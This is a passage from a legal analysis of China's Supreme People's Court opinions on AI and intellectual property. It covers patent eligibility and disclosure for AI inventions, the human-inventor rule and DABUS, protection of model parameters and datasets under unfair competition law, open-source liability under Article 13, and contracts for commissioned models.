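The second example is a self-driving car whose model uses pedestrians' age and sex to decide whom to protect and whom to hit when a collision is unavoidable. CNIPA refuses the patent because the method contradicts the public's belief that all lives are equal, and because it would reinforce prejudice and weaken trust in the technology. A model that used only speeds, distances and directions would avoid this objection but would still have to meet the other requirements for a patent.

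Liu Xin (2025), in *人工智能时代科技伦理的专利法回应*, argues that AI strains the public-morals rule and its ethics review because the existing rule cannot be interpreted to cover some moral objections. Liu proposes both interpreting the existing provisions for AI and developing new rules. Public morality is a vague standard for an examiner to apply to, for example, software that ranks job applicants. A patent applicant can more easily anticipate an objection that the invention breaches a specific statute.

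The Court left open whether training on unlicensed books infringes copyright. If it does, a competitor might invoke the exclusion against a patented training method, arguing that the method involves unlawful data collection. That argument would probably fail against most patents, because a method claimed as training on "text" can be carried out with licensed text. The mattress system was different because the applicant's description included unlawful collection. The argument would be stronger against a claim that required scraping websites against their owners' stated wishes.

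### How much of a neural network the applicant must reveal

Article 14 requires an AI patent's description to let an ordinary skilled person carry out the invention. If the description does this, courts must find the disclosure sufficient. This is the usual rule under Article 26 of the Patent Law, but it is hard to apply to neural networks. CNIPA acknowledges in the trial guidelines that a model's internal reasoning is hard to explain, and that even someone using the same model and settings may struggle to get the expected result.

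The details an applicant must disclose depend on what is new in the invention. According to China IP Law Update's translation, an applicant who has built or trained a new model should generally describe its necessary modules, layers or connections, and the specific steps and parameters used to train it. An applicant who has applied a model to a particular field should explain how the model and the field fit together, how the inputs and outputs are set, and how the inputs relate to the outputs.

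"Parameters" here most naturally means the settings needed for training, such as how far each step changes the weights. CNIPA does not appear to expect applicants to disclose the final weights, which number in the billions for a large model. A skilled person who follows the instructions will get different weights, so the sensible test is whether the new model also solves the problem.

Two examples in the Examination Guidelines show how much an applicant may leave out of a patent description. The first is a method of extracting features from pictures of faces. One network divides the face into regions and others analyse each region. To improve accuracy, the applicant put a spatial transformation network inside the first network to find the regions, but did not say where. CNIPA accepts the description because both kinds of network were well known, and a skilled person would understand that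 the spatial transformation network works anywhere inside the first.

The second applicant claimed to predict cancer from blood tests and photographs of faces. Blood tests contain dozens of measurements, and the applicant did not explain which ones mattered or how to weight them. Researchers have so far not established a link between faces and tumours, apart from a few diseases such as skin cancer of the face. The applicant supplied no results showing that the method was more accurate than existing tumour markers, or even than guessing. CNIPA finds the disclosure insufficient because a skilled person could not tell that the invention works.

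The applicant could have avoided the refusal by listing the measurements and including a test on real patients. Both had to be in the original application, because CNIPA assesses disclosure on the original description and claims. A company that files before finishing its validation therefore risks losing the whole patent.

The disclosure requirement conflicts with companies' wish to keep their methods secret. Companies often regard their data mixture and training settings as their most valuable secrets, and a skilled person may need these details to carry out the invention. In a copyright suit, a court can protect a developer's training records with a confidentiality order, but a published patent application is open to every competitor, and any trade secret in it is permanently lost.

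A company can reduce the conflict by patenting what others could work out from the product, such as how a camera processes an image, and keeping its training recipe secret. A patent is less valuable if competitors would run the method only on their own servers, because the owner might never discover the infringement. But secrecy does not protect against a competitor who develops the same method independently, and that competitor may patent it. Unfair competition law also protects models against some forms of copying, though not against independent development.

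### DABUS and the human inventor

Under the last part of Article 14 of the Opinions, a natural person who uses AI to complete an invention is the inventor if that person made a creative contribution to its "substantive features". The Court took this wording from the definition of an inventor in Article 14 of the Patent Law's implementing regulations. The regulations exclude people who only organised the work, supplied materials or equipment, or helped in other auxiliary ways.

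CNIPA had already barred applicants from naming an AI as inventor. The law firm Han Kun's *人工智能辅助发明的专利保护（一）* (2024) traces the ban to the revision of the Examination Guidelines completed at the end of 2023, the first version to mention AI. The revision in force since 1 January 2026 added an explicit statement that an inventor must be a natural person. It also requires applicants to give identity information for every inventor and bans false names, so it mostly makes the existing rule harder to evade. Chambers' guide calls China's position on AI inventors clearer than its case-by-case approach to copyright.

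In the trial guidelines, CNIPA reasons that an inventor has the right to be named and to share in the proceeds, and that only someone who can hold civil rights can have either right. This explains why an AI cannot be the inventor, but not by itself why nobody should get a patent for an invention made by AI alone, since the law could have given the patent to the AI's owner.

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, has tested whether an AI can be an inventor by naming his AI system DABUS as the inventor in patent applications around the world. According to ip fray's *China's top court reinforces human-inventor rule*, CNIPA refused his Chinese application and upheld the refusal on re-examination. His challenge in the Beijing Intellectual Property Court was still pending when the Supreme People's Court issued the Opinions. In *Thaler v. Vidal*, a US federal appeals court rejected his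 argument that an AI can be an inventor. The World Intellectual Property Organization's *人工智能与发明人资格（SCP/37/5的更新）*, updated in August 2026, compiles such rulings and national rules on AI inventors.

Thaler will very probably lose in Beijing too. He could meet the formal requirement by naming himself as the inventor, but Article 14 also excludes inventions to which no natural person made a substantial contribution, and he has always argued that DABUS invented without him. CNIPA's trial guidelines use a food container designed autonomously by an AI as an example of an AI-generated invention, and a food container is one of the inventions Thaler credits to DABUS.

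People's Court Daily leaves this exclusion out of its summary of Article 14. 安's account puts it in the rule on subject matter, alongside illegality and public morality. That placement could matter because CNIPA can invalidate a granted patent only on grounds listed in the implementing regulations. The list includes unpatentable subject matter but not naming the wrong inventor, so a competitor could use the exclusion to attack a granted patent.

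The owner has a strong reply: neither the Patent Law nor its implementing regulations lists the lack of a human contribution as a defect in subject matter. The Opinions rank below both, and even below a judicial interpretation, so it is doubtful that they can add a ground for refusal. A competitor could instead invoke the duty of good faith, which is a listed ground, and argue that an applicant who names a person who contributed nothing has made a false statement. That argument does not depend on the Opinions.

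### What counts as a creative contribution

The best guide to what counts as a creative contribution is a judgment about a COVID-19 drug, although the case did not involve AI. Yolanda Wang (2026) explains the judgment in *China's Supreme People's Court Issues First Public Decision Defining China's Inventorship Standard*. In early 2020, Guo, a hospital doctor, had the idea that drugs blocking the androgen receptor might prevent infection and reduce severe inflammation. Guo's team sent research materials to a company that owned such a drug, proxalutamide, and later helped design the clinical trials. The company applied for a patent on using the drug against COVID-19 and did not name Guo as an inventor.

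CNIPA objected that the use against the original virus was no longer new, because the company had already disclosed it. The company deleted the claims to that use, kept only the use against later variants, and then argued that the variants were the inventive part. The first court found that the company had changed the claims deliberately to avoid Guo's contribution, in breach of good faith, and the Supreme People's Court agreed. It recognised Guo as an inventor and ordered the company to correct the patent register and publish a correction for 30 days.

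Several of the Court's reasons apply directly to work with AI. It held that finding the technical problem and proposing the inventive idea are critical creative contributions because an invention starts with them. Judges should consider the whole process, not only the claims that survive. They should also keep inventorship separate from inventive step, although the law uses "substantive features" for both. Wang concludes that a person can be an inventor even if their contribution was not new or inventive by itself.

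The judgment helps people who use AI, because a scientist who has the idea for a treatment could be its inventor even if a model designed the molecule. But Guo's idea was specific, and the company could not show that anyone there had thought of it first. The judgment does not mean that everyone who gives a model a well-known problem is an inventor.

### A hypothetical chemist and a list of proteins

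Suppose a chemist named Gao at a drug company wants a protein (a "binder") that attaches to a particular receptor on cancer cells. Researchers have known for years that blocking this receptor slows the disease. Gao gives a general-purpose model the receptor's published structure and asks for binders. The model returns 200 ranked designs. Gao picks ten, a contract laboratory tests them, and one works. The company applies for a patent on it and names Gao as the inventor.

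How much credit Gao deserves for the choice depends partly on how often such designs work. Suppose that each of the 200 has a 10 percent chance, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of ten works is then:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

Gao would have had about a 65 percent chance of finding a binder by picking the ten at random. On these facts, Gao is probably not an inventor. The substantive feature of the invention is the protein's sequence, which came from the model. The problem was well known, and Gao contributed no new idea for solving it. The laboratory ran routine tests, which count as auxiliary work. The model's developer supplied a general tool and knew nothing about this receptor, so its engineers are not inventors.

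The best counterargument is that chemists have always tested many candidates to find the few drugs that work, and have received patents on what they found. But those chemists usually decided which compounds to make. In CNIPA's own example of an AI-assisted invention, AI identifies a binding site on a protein and people eventually obtain a new drug compound. Here, by contrast, the AI supplied the compound after people gave it the target.

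Small changes in what Gao does could change the answer:

| What Gao does | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Picks from the model's list, as above | Probably no inventor, so no valid patent |
| Rejects the top designs because they would also attach to healthy heart cells, and tells the model which region to redesign | Probably the inventor, since this reasoning shaped the final protein |
| Discovers that blocking the receptor treats a different disease, then asks for binders | Very probably an inventor of the new treatment, on the reasoning in Guo's case; less certain for the protein itself |
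| Replaces several amino acids by hand to make the protein stable at body temperature | Probably the inventor of the improved protein |
| Sets up a system that chooses the receptor, designs the binder and orders the tests without further instructions | Article 14 excludes the invention |

The second row is the most likely to cause disputes. Choosing for a reason can be creative, but a reason any chemist would know, such as avoiding proteins that clump together, adds little. Judges in copyright cases have faced the same difficulty with people who generate many pictures and keep one. Gao has an advantage over those claimants because a technical reason, unlike a matter of taste, can be tested in a laboratory.

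Article 14 also describes the required human contribution in two slightly different ways. A person must make a *creative* contribution to be the inventor, but an invention falls outside patent protection only if nobody made a *substantial* one. Under a literal reading, someone who spent a year running difficult tests might have contributed substantially but not creatively, leaving a patentable invention with no inventor. The Court probably meant the same threshold in both places. CNIPA's answers to common questions likewise distinguish AI-assisted from AI-generated inventions by whether a person contributed substantially.

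Even if Gao is the inventor, the patent could fail for lack of an inventive step. A competitor could show that anyone who gives the same model the same published structure gets the same protein. Gao would reply that nobody could have known in advance which designs would work, since about nine in ten fail. This argument is reasonable at that success rate but would weaken if models became more reliable.

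### Records that prove a human contribution

Gao's most useful record would be a dated note, written before the first prompt, describing the problem, the proposed solution and the reasons for expecting it to work. In Guo's case, the materials sent to the company on 8 February 2020 showed who had the idea first. A note written after the model's first response proves much less, because Gao could have learned the idea from the model.

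The company should also keep the complete exchange with the model, including the model's version and any files Gao uploaded. An edited selection would raise suspicion that the missing part contained the invention. For each design Gao rejected or changed, the notebook should record the technical reason at the time, and the test results should show whether that reason was sound. If Gao changed amino acids by hand, the company needs the sequences from before and after the change.

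Records should name the people involved as well as describe the steps. Wang recommends written evidence of each creative contribution, especially from research partners, and contracts that state who will own the results. She also warns against removing inventors after filing. If Gao's colleague suggested the new disease and Gao only operated the model, the colleague is more likely to be the inventor. The company should not list Gao just because Gao's account produced the protein.

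These records have to connect the chemist's technical ideas to the features that make the invention work, whereas records supporting copyright in a picture have to connect the artist's personal choices to its visible expression. Gao's three hundred prompts would be weak evidence of inventorship if they all repeated the same request, but a single prompt with an original idea for a treatment could be enough.

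### Could an examiner or a court detect that no human contributed?

An examiner normally would not notice, because under the Examination Guidelines examiners generally do not check whether the named inventor made a creative contribution unless there is evidence that they did not. The new identity requirements confirm that Gao is a real person but do not show whether Gao invented anything. An examiner might become suspicious if one person were named as the inventor of hundreds of unrelated proteins in a month, but most applications would show no such sign.

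The people who know the truth also have little reason to tell it. Gao may want the inventor's reward, which Wang puts at no less than 4,000 yuan for an invention patent if no agreement or company rule sets the amount, and may also be entitled to a share of the profits. If Gao sued for the money, the company could defend itself by saying that the model had done everything, but that would give competitors the best argument against its patent. In Guo's case, both sides wanted the patent to be valid and disagreed only about who deserved credit.

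A competitor has a motive to challenge the patent but lacks the records. Chinese courts normally treat a granted patent as valid in an infringement suit, so the competitor has to ask CNIPA to invalidate it and can then challenge CNIPA's decision in court. The compulsory disclosure of training records under Article 12 would not help, because it applies to developers who deny infringing copyright. The competitor could run Gao's likely prompt on the same version of the model. If the model produced the patented sequence, that would strongly suggest that the model had designed it, but Gao could still have contributed the idea for the treatment.

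In court, judges have better tools, including the technical experts provided for in Article 17. An expert could ask Gao why the protein has its shape and compare the answer with the notebook and the model's log. Someone who only picked from a list would struggle to answer, though Gao could have learned the explanation from the model afterwards. If the company withheld the log, the judge could draw an adverse inference.

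Some companies will therefore obtain patents on inventions that no human made, and most will never be challenged over it. The exclusion will matter mainly for valuable patents, because a competitor facing a large damages claim can afford the experts. ip fray expects future litigation to test how much human contribution is enough. Until then, a company that relies on a model for the central idea should have one of its scientists develop that idea further before filing, and record what the scientist added.

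## Model parameters, datasets and open-source code: protecting and sharing what AI is built from

Even if a company keeps its training method secret, a competitor may copy the finished model file. Training data is just as easy to copy. Chinese courts had acted against both kinds of copying before September 2026, mainly through unfair competition law. The Supreme People's Court then addressed data in Article 16 of the Opinions. Article 13 covers the misuse of code that developers have shared openly.

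### The comic-face model

In 2020 the short-video company Douyin released a camera effect that redraws a person's face as a comic character. A similar effect appeared in B612, a camera app operated by Yiruike. Douyin sued, claiming that Yiruike was using Douyin's model. *人工智能3.0*, an essay collection by the law firm Zhong Lun (中伦), includes a chapter on the case, which it calls China's first over unlicensed use of another company's model structure and parameters.

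A model's structure is the number and type of its layers and how they connect, and its parameters are mostly its weights. The court found the two models highly similar in both.

Similar pictures alone would have been weak evidence, since two companies can each train a model to draw in the same comic style. A shared structure is only slightly stronger evidence, because engineers often use published designs. Matching parameters are much stronger evidence. Training normally starts from random numbers, so two teams that use the same design, and even the same data, end up with different parameters.

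Even two models that behave identically will usually store their numbers in a different order. If an engineer swaps two units in a layer, together with their connections, the output does not change. A layer with 64 such units can therefore be arranged in this many equivalent ways:

64! ≈ 1.3 × 10⁸⁹

A company that trained its own model would almost certainly end up with the units in a different order from its competitor's. An expert has to rule out the innocent explanation that both companies started from the same public model and changed it only slightly. A copier can also disguise a stolen model by shuffling the units or training it a little further, so the expert should match up the units before comparing the numbers.

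This method would not detect distillation, in which a competitor trains a new model on the outputs of Douyin's effect, because the new model would have its own parameters. Douyin would need other evidence, such as records of one customer submitting hundreds of thousands of faces, or odd mistakes that both models make.

### Why the court used unfair competition law

The first court decided for Douyin under Article 2 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, a general clause that requires businesses to act in good faith and follow business ethics. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld the decision in 2025, and Yiruike had to pay damages. Douyin had gained a competitive advantage by investing in developing and training the model, and Yiruike had taken the result without a comparable investment.

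Copyright would have been a poor basis for the claim. Douyin's engineers wrote the training program, but the training process set the parameters, and nobody chose them one by one as a form of expression. The model's structure is closer to a method, which copyright does not protect. Douyin could more easily have claimed copyright in the source code, but a competitor can run another company's parameters with its own code.

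Trade secret law has a different weakness, because under the Supreme People's Court's rules a company does not infringe if it works out a secret by taking apart a product it obtained lawfully. Real-time camera effects usually run on the customer's phone, so the app has to deliver the model to every user. A developer that runs its model only on its own servers is in a stronger position because users don't receive a copy.

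The general clause fills this gap without giving Douyin a monopoly. Yiruike could still study the effect, collect its own pictures and train a competing model. But business ethics is a vague standard, so a developer cannot be sure how much copying a court will tolerate. For example, if a company copied only the first few layers of a model and retrained the rest, a judge might see that as either free riding or ordinary engineering. The State Council's recent five-year plan for intellectual property calls for better rules on protecting algorithms, according to the Supreme People's Court's release, so legislation may eventually give a clearer answer.

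### Secret algorithms built from public models

Many companies will still rely on trade secrets. 吴 and 郑 (2026), lawyers at Han Kun, explain that trade secret protection covers more kinds of information than patents or copyright, arises automatically and requires no publication. But its limits are unclear because an AI product combines many elements and outsiders cannot easily see how they work together.

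In early 2025, the Supreme People's Court selected a Shenzhen case as a model case on protecting technological innovation. An internet company had built a system that tracked news, recommended articles to each reader and summarised them. A competitor whose development team overlapped with the company's used substantially the same recommendation algorithm to raise money and launch a rival app. The competitor argued that the algorithm could not be secret because it used published models.

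The court nevertheless protected the algorithm as a trade secret. This is sensible, because a published model is only one part of the algorithm. Competitors may not know which models a company combines, what information it feeds into them or how much weight it gives each result, and these choices may be expensive to work out. But a claimant has to identify them precisely. If it describes its secret only as "our recommendation algorithm", the defendant can reply that every company in the industry has such an algorithm.

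### The speech recordings

人民网, the website of People's Daily, illustrates Article 16 with a dispute about speech data. Company A spent almost three years collecting recordings for a dataset, then discovered that Company B was letting registered users of its website download part of the dataset.

The website does not name the companies, but it is probably describing *Datatang v. Yinmu*, which has closely similar facts. Datatang, a Beijing data company, had built a collection of 1,505 hours of Mandarin speech recorded on mobile phones and released about 200 hours of it under an open-source licence. Yinmu, a Shanghai company, offered that subset on its own website.

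The Beijing Internet Court ordered Yinmu to pay 102,300 yuan, including costs. On 28 June 2024 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld the result after considering three kinds of protection:

- **Copyright.** The subset was not an original compilation, because there was nothing distinctive about how Datatang had selected or arranged the recordings.
- **Trade secrets.** The subset was no longer secret, because Datatang had published it.
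- **Unfair competition.** Datatang had invested in collecting the recordings and had a commercial interest worth protecting. Yinmu had harmed that interest by redistributing the recordings without following the licence, contrary to the ethics of the data industry.

The last finding matters to anyone who publishes data. Datatang had given up secrecy but kept some control, because the licence set conditions and the court used them to judge whether Yinmu had behaved fairly. Without those conditions, Datatang would have had a much weaker case.

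Datatang had also registered the dataset under Beijing's trial system for data intellectual property. The courts accepted the registration certificate as initial evidence that Datatang had an interest in the data and had collected it lawfully, which Yinmu could have rebutted with contrary evidence. Registration did not create a new property right, but the certificate is still useful to a company that would otherwise have to produce thousands of speakers' consent forms.

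### What Article 16 protects

Under Article 16, as 人民网 quotes it, courts must protect an AI developer that has lawfully obtained data and enjoys the corresponding rights in it. The article names four ways of obtaining data:

- collecting or generating it, for instance by paying people to record sentences;
- deriving it from other data, for instance by adding transcripts and labels to the recordings;
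- acquiring it from a previous holder by transfer;
- using it under a licence.

The list ends with "and other means", so a court could protect a developer that obtained data in some other lawful way, such as from a government open-data website.

Under the article, developers must "enjoy the corresponding rights" before a court protects them, but the quoted passage does not define those rights. China has no general statute on who owns data, and Article 127 of the Civil Code only defers to other laws. Judges therefore still have to look for a right in copyright, trade secret or unfair competition law, or in a contract.

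How a developer obtained its data also affects what it can claim. Datatang could sue because it had made the recordings. A speech-recognition company that had licensed them could defend its own use, but its ability to stop Yinmu from distributing them would depend on whether its licence was exclusive and gave it the right to sue.

The word "lawfully" will cause the most disputes. Voices are personal information, so a company that recorded customer calls without a legal basis would struggle to get a court to protect the resulting dataset. Scraped data raises the competition problem that 叶 and colleagues describe, since large-scale scraping can be unfair to the platform.

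The question is hardest when a developer has assembled a dataset from unlicensed novels. The Court left open whether training on them infringes copyright. If it does, the developer may not have obtained the data lawfully, and a competitor who stole the dataset could use this uncertainty as a defence. A court should be reluctant to let the competitor benefit from the developer's possible infringement, and it could stop the competitor without deciding whether the novelists also have a claim. But it should not award the developer damages for the value of the novels themselves.

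### Copyright, trade secret or neither

Article 16 adds that courts should apply the Copyright Law to data or datasets that qualify as compilations or other works. Under Article 15 of that law, a compilation can consist entirely of material without copyright, such as temperatures or addresses, if someone selected or arranged it in an original way.

Most training datasets are poor candidates for copyright protection. Their makers usually want them to be as complete and balanced as possible, and arrange them so that a computer can read them easily. These practical aims leave little room for personal choice. Copyright requires originality, which a dataset can lack even if it cost millions of yuan to make.

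A trade secret does not have to be original, but it must stay secret. The same recordings can therefore be protected differently depending on what their owner does with them.

| Dataset | Compilation copyright | Trade secret | Other protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard sentences read by thousands of people, stored on a server that only a few employees can open | Probably not | Yes | Unfair competition |
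| The same recordings, released free under a licence | Probably not | No | The licence; unfair competition |
| 500 paintings chosen by an art historian to teach a model how painters use light, published online | Probably, in the selection | No | Any separate copyright in the paintings |
| Every post from a public forum, saved in the order of download | No | Possibly, if the forum has since closed and few other copies exist | Doubtful if the scraping was unlawful |

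Copyright in a selection gives narrow protection. Someone who copied all 500 paintings would infringe the art historian's copyright, but someone who copied twenty might not have taken enough of the selection to infringe it. The art historian would also need permission from any painter whose copyright had not expired.

Speech datasets may also be protected by the neighbouring right of record producers, because the Copyright Law's implementing regulations define a sound recording broadly enough to include speech. A company in Datatang's position could consider pleading this right as well. The right would not cover photographs or text.

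Since 15 October 2025, a revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law has also prohibited businesses from using fraud, coercion, circumvention of technical controls or other improper means to obtain or use data that a competitor lawfully holds. The claimant must show harm to its interests and to competition. This rule fits a scraper who breaks through a login page, but it fits Yinmu less clearly, because anyone could download Datatang's subset and the wrong was redistributing it in breach of the licence. A court might still need the general clause in such a case.

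On 26 November 2026 the National Data Administration, China's data policy agency, published draft opinions on data rules for AI. The agency wants to apply the data property system to AI companies' use of data (Jiemian News, 2026, *国家数据局：推动数据产权制度在人工智能用数领域运用*). This system, from a 2022 policy, separates the rights to hold data, to process and use it, and to sell data products. Those categories could help define the "corresponding rights" in Article 16, but an agency's opinions cannot create property rights that bind courts as a statute would.

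### A free module and an infringing user

Datatang sued somebody who misused what it had shared, but a developer who shares code can also be sued. Suppose a student named Wen writes a small program that searches a folder for pictures of a chosen cartoon character and crops them to the same size. Wen publishes it free of charge as open source. A toy company uses it to prepare screenshots of a fox from a television series, trains a model on them and sells mugs with the images the model generates. The owner of the series sues both the company and Wen.

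Wen's licence probably disclaims the author's liability. That clause can affect a claim by the toy company, which accepted the licence, but not one by the owner of the series, who did not. Wen therefore needs a defence in the general law against the owner's claim.

Article 13 contains two rules. Under the first, according to 安, courts should consider four factors when they decide whether the developers and providers of open-source software, or those who build on it later, are liable for infringement: the type of licence, its restrictions, the steps taken on safety and compliance, and how much the publisher disclosed. Courts should then give the open-source developers and providers "appropriate" relief from liability.

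The second rule covers people who provide some of the code modules needed to develop AI software as free, open-source code. If they publicly explain the modules' functions and safety risks, a court may find them not liable when another person's use of a module causes infringement.

Wen fits the second rule well. The program is a free component, not a finished product, and a film studio could lawfully use it to sort its own archive. The toy company chose the fox, collected the screenshots and sold the mugs. Wen only needs to have described what the program does and what could go wrong.

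The phrase "safety risks" may not cover copyright risks, because programmers normally use it for problems such as security holes and dangerous failures. Wen should therefore add a sentence saying that the program does not check who owns a picture. That sentence would support a defence under the first rule if the second did not apply.

The exemption would not protect Wen from every claim. If Wen had copied part of the program from a commercial product, the infringement would be Wen's own, not the result of someone else's use. If Wen had advertised the program as a way to clone characters from any television show, a judge could decline to apply the exemption, because the article says only that courts "may" find no liability. Guangming Online's *开源创新能有多大容错空间？* (2026) quotes Zhao Jingwu, an associate professor of law at Beihang University, as saying that the exemption does not free open-source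 publishers from all liability.

### How the four factors work

Zhao Jingwu reads the factors as a test of whether a publisher took reasonable care. On that reading, each factor should matter only so far as it relates to something the publisher could have done about the infringement.

Open-source licences differ mainly in what they require of people who pass the code on. Under a permissive licence such as MIT, Wen's users may build the program into a closed commercial product if they keep the copyright notice. Under a copyleft licence such as the GPL, anyone who distributes a modified version must release its source code on the same terms. Neither licence would have prevented the mugs, so the choice should make little difference to Wen's liability.

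Restrictions on use are more relevant. In the 中伦 collection, the lawyer Cai Peng suggests that future legislation may encourage publishers to forbid illegal uses in their licences, such as spreading false information or attacking computer networks. But under the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, the most widely used one, a licence may not exclude any field of use. A publisher who adds a long list of forbidden uses may look more careful to a judge but no longer count as "open source" in the sense most programmers accept. Courts should read "open source" broadly, since the Supreme People's Court listed restrictions as a factor and can hardly have meant them to disqualify a publisher.

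Safety measures and disclosure depend on what the software can do. A warning is enough for a program that crops pictures, but someone who releases a complete image generator can reasonably do more, such as removing famous characters from the training data or including a filter that is on by default.

Zhao Jingwu also thinks the article in substance recognises open-source licences as legally effective. Chinese courts had already enforced such licences, including the GPL, so this confirms existing practice. The newer part of Article 13 is that a publisher's licence and documentation can count in its favour against someone who never agreed to the licence.

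### Why the Court gave free publishers relief

The official commentary justifies the relief on the grounds that those who publish for free do not profit and lack control. 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026) quotes Shen Weixing, who heads an institute on AI and law at Tsinghua University, giving the same reasons and adding that open source helps others develop AI further. Xiao Youdan told 安 that the factors clarify the boundary of liability, which had been unclear, and show that the courts want to protect open source.

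Cheng defends the exemption by arguing, correctly, that strict liability would crush open-source communities and small developers before it hurt large companies. But the alternative to the exemption was fault-based liability, which is already the default under Article 3. A student who publishes a harmless program is rarely at fault for what a toy company does with it. The practical benefit of Article 13 is that Wen knows in advance what to do and is more likely to get a quick decision if somebody sues.

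A 2024 law journal article, *人工智能产品责任的立法更新*, argues that AI product liability law does not need a separate open-source defence. The article is about defective products, but its objection also applies to copyright. If the ordinary rules already protect careful publishers, a special exemption matters most to careless ones. The disclosure condition partly answers this objection, although a publisher could meet it by accurately describing a program that does obvious harm. Because the exemption is worded with "may", judges can refuse it in such a case.

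Cai Peng takes a middle position. He expects an exemption for open-source models to become a practical issue in any future AI statute, but says developers should qualify only if they provide documentation and basic technical measures against illegal output. Article 13 requires documentation for its specific exemption but makes safety measures only one factor in the general rule. The Court's version is better for small modules, which often have no output to filter, while Cai's makes more sense for complete models.

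### Are model weights a "code module"?

Some of the most valuable things companies now release openly are the weights of trained models. Whether the specific exemption covers them is doubtful.

The wording suggests that the exemption does not cover model weights. Weights are not code in the ordinary sense, since nobody writes them and they do nothing until a program loads them. The exemption also covers "some" of the modules needed to develop AI software, which suggests it is meant for parts that others assemble. But a released image generator can produce a picture of a protected character within minutes of being downloaded.

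The purpose of the rule supports the opposite conclusion. Like Wen, somebody who gives away weights earns nothing from the licence and cannot see what people do with them. 安 also begins the subject by listing base models, alongside training tools and data-processing tools, among the open-source resources on which AI development depends. A developer who wants to build a medical chatbot needs a base model at least as much as a program for cropping pictures.

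But unlike most modules, weights can themselves supply the infringing expression. Wen's program contains no part of the fox. If an image model generates the fox from its name alone, the expression came from the model, whose publisher chose the training data. It would be strange to say that only the user's conduct had caused the infringement. But if the user adds a LoRA model trained on pictures of the fox, the base model's publisher has contributed no more to the fox than Wen did.

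The best approach would be to treat weights as open-source software under the general rule and reserve the specific exemption for cases where the protected expression came from elsewhere. A publisher of weights could then get relief if it had documented the model and taken reasonable precautions, but would not escape liability just by describing the risks. This fits Article 2, under which courts should distinguish open-source models from closed ones.

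Fang Jianzhong (2026), a professor at Hangzhou Dianzi University, writes in *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”* that the limits of the exemption for open and closed models still need clearer rules. *Open-Source AI* (2025), a research report hosted by Shanghai Jiao Tong University, notes serious disagreement over the definition of an open model, because AI models develop differently from traditional software. Some developers call a model open if they release the weights, while others also expect the training code and information about the data.

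That disagreement matters in practice to a copyright owner because, if the publisher released only weights, the owner cannot tell whether the fox was in the training data. Since disclosure is one of the four factors, a publisher who wants relief should describe the data as well as the model.

### When free software earns money

Large companies usually release free models for commercial reasons, such as attracting customers to a paid cloud service, selling technical support or persuading engineers to use their other products. The exemption requires that the module be provided "free and open source", but does not specify whether it still applies if the publisher earns money elsewhere.

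According to the commentary, free publishers do not profit from *licensing*. If that is the test, a company that charges nothing for its model but sells support still counts as a free publisher. A company that lets students use the model free but charges large businesses a licence fee does profit from licensing, at least from those businesses. It should not get the exemption when a paying customer infringes, but it could argue for the exemption when a student does.

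This line is workable but generous to big companies. A cloud business can earn far more from a free model than a small programmer could from a paid one. A court can account for this under the general rule by expecting more safety measures from a company that can afford them. A test that counted any benefit to the publisher would be too broad, since even Wen might get a job because of the program.

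The company's liability also depends on how much control it has. If it also runs the model on its own servers for paying customers, it can see their prompts and block them, so Article 12 applies to that service as it would to any ordinary provider's. The company could be liable for a fox image generated on its own website but not for the same image generated by someone who downloaded the model.

The National Data Administration's November draft would help a wider group, as it does not appear to be limited to free software. Yicai (2026) reports in *国家数据局征求意见* that AI companies which had followed the law and taken reasonable measures could cite that conduct as a factual basis for reducing or removing their liability. This mostly repeats what follows from fault liability, but it would encourage companies to set up complaints channels and emergency procedures before anything goes wrong.

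### When a commissioned model falls short

Companies also share technology through contracts, and Article 15 concerns how the parties perform them. People's Court Daily lists liability for breach among the problems AI has made more prominent, but describes no new test for when a developer is in breach. Judges therefore have to start from the Civil Code, which has a chapter on technology contracts.

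Suppose a hospital pays a company to build a model that finds fractures in X-rays with 95 percent accuracy, but the delivered model reaches only 88 percent. If the company used too little data or skipped its tests, it is in breach and may have to repair the model, refund part of the price or pay damages. If the hospital promised 50,000 labelled X-rays and supplied 5,000, the hospital may be in breach instead, because a customer has to provide the materials and cooperation it agreed to.

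Research may also fail even though both sides did everything properly. Article 858 of the Civil Code covers research that fails wholly or partly because of technical difficulties that nobody could overcome. The parties can agree in the contract who bears the loss. If they have not, and the contract's other terms and trade practice do not settle the question, they share the loss reasonably. A party that discovers such a difficulty must promptly tell the other and try to limit the loss. If it does not, it must pay for any additional loss that results.

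A developer would prefer to blame every disappointing result on an insurmountable difficulty. The hospital could respond by showing that another company's model had reached 95 percent on similar X-rays. Such evidence becomes easier to find as AI improves, but a judge should consider what was possible when the developer did the work, not at the time of the trial.

The risk-sharing rule also applies only to contracts for developing something new. If the company merely adjusted the settings of an existing product, a court might classify the agreement as a technical service contract, and the company would find it harder to make the hospital share the cost of failure.

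The test itself can cause a dispute. If the hospital checks the model on 200 X-rays, the result has a margin of error of about three percentage points:

1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 200) ≈ 0.03

A score of 93 percent would therefore not prove that the model fell short, while 88 percent would be very hard to attribute to chance. The contract should specify the test images, their number and the lowest acceptable score. It should also specify whether missing a fracture counts the same as reporting one that isn't there, because when few patients have fractures, a model can miss many of them and still have high overall accuracy.

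The parties should also agree on ownership. Under Article 861 of the Civil Code, if the contract does not settle who may use secret technology developed for a customer, both sides may generally use and transfer it. After the hospital pays for the model, the developer could therefore sell it to another hospital nearby. The developer may not transfer the model to anyone else before delivering it to the first hospital, but that gives the first hospital only a short advantage.

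In *AI 纠纷解决（一）*, 赵, 叶 and 陆 (2026), lawyers at Han Kun, describe typical disputes, including those over custom model development, data licences, rented computing power and compliance with open-source terms. The damage is often irreversible, and electronic evidence is easily lost. For example, a developer that updates its model every week may no longer have the version that failed the hospital's test.

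Many technology companies send such disputes to arbitration, where orders to protect evidence used to be difficult to obtain. The revised Arbitration Law, in force since 1 March 2026, expressly allows orders that require or forbid particular conduct, improves the procedure for preserving evidence and requires courts to handle such applications promptly. The hospital could ask for an order to keep the failed version and its training records. A contract clause requiring the developer to deposit a copy of each delivered version with a neutral third party would be cheaper.
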